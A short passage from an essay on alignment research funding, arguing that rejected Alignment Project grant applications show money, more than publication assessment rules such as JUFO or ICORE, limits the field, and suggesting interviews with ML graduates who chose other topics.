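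The demand for grants also suggests that alignment research is limited more by money than by academics' willingness to do it. More than 740 applications to the Alignment Project failed. Some came from companies and non-profits, but many must have come from academics ready to work on alignment under their countries' existing assessment rules. A second round of the same size would pay for about 60 more projects, which would probably do more for technical alignment research than any change to JUFO or ICORE.

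This argument is weaker for people who never apply for a grant. A postdoctoral researcher who expects the next hiring committee to count only main-conference papers may choose a subject that is less risky for their career long before drafting a proposal. That person would not appear in the grant statistics or in a survey of safety researchers. To find such people, somebody would have to interview recent machine learning PhD graduates who considered alignment but chose something else, and ask for their reasons before mentioning publication rules.
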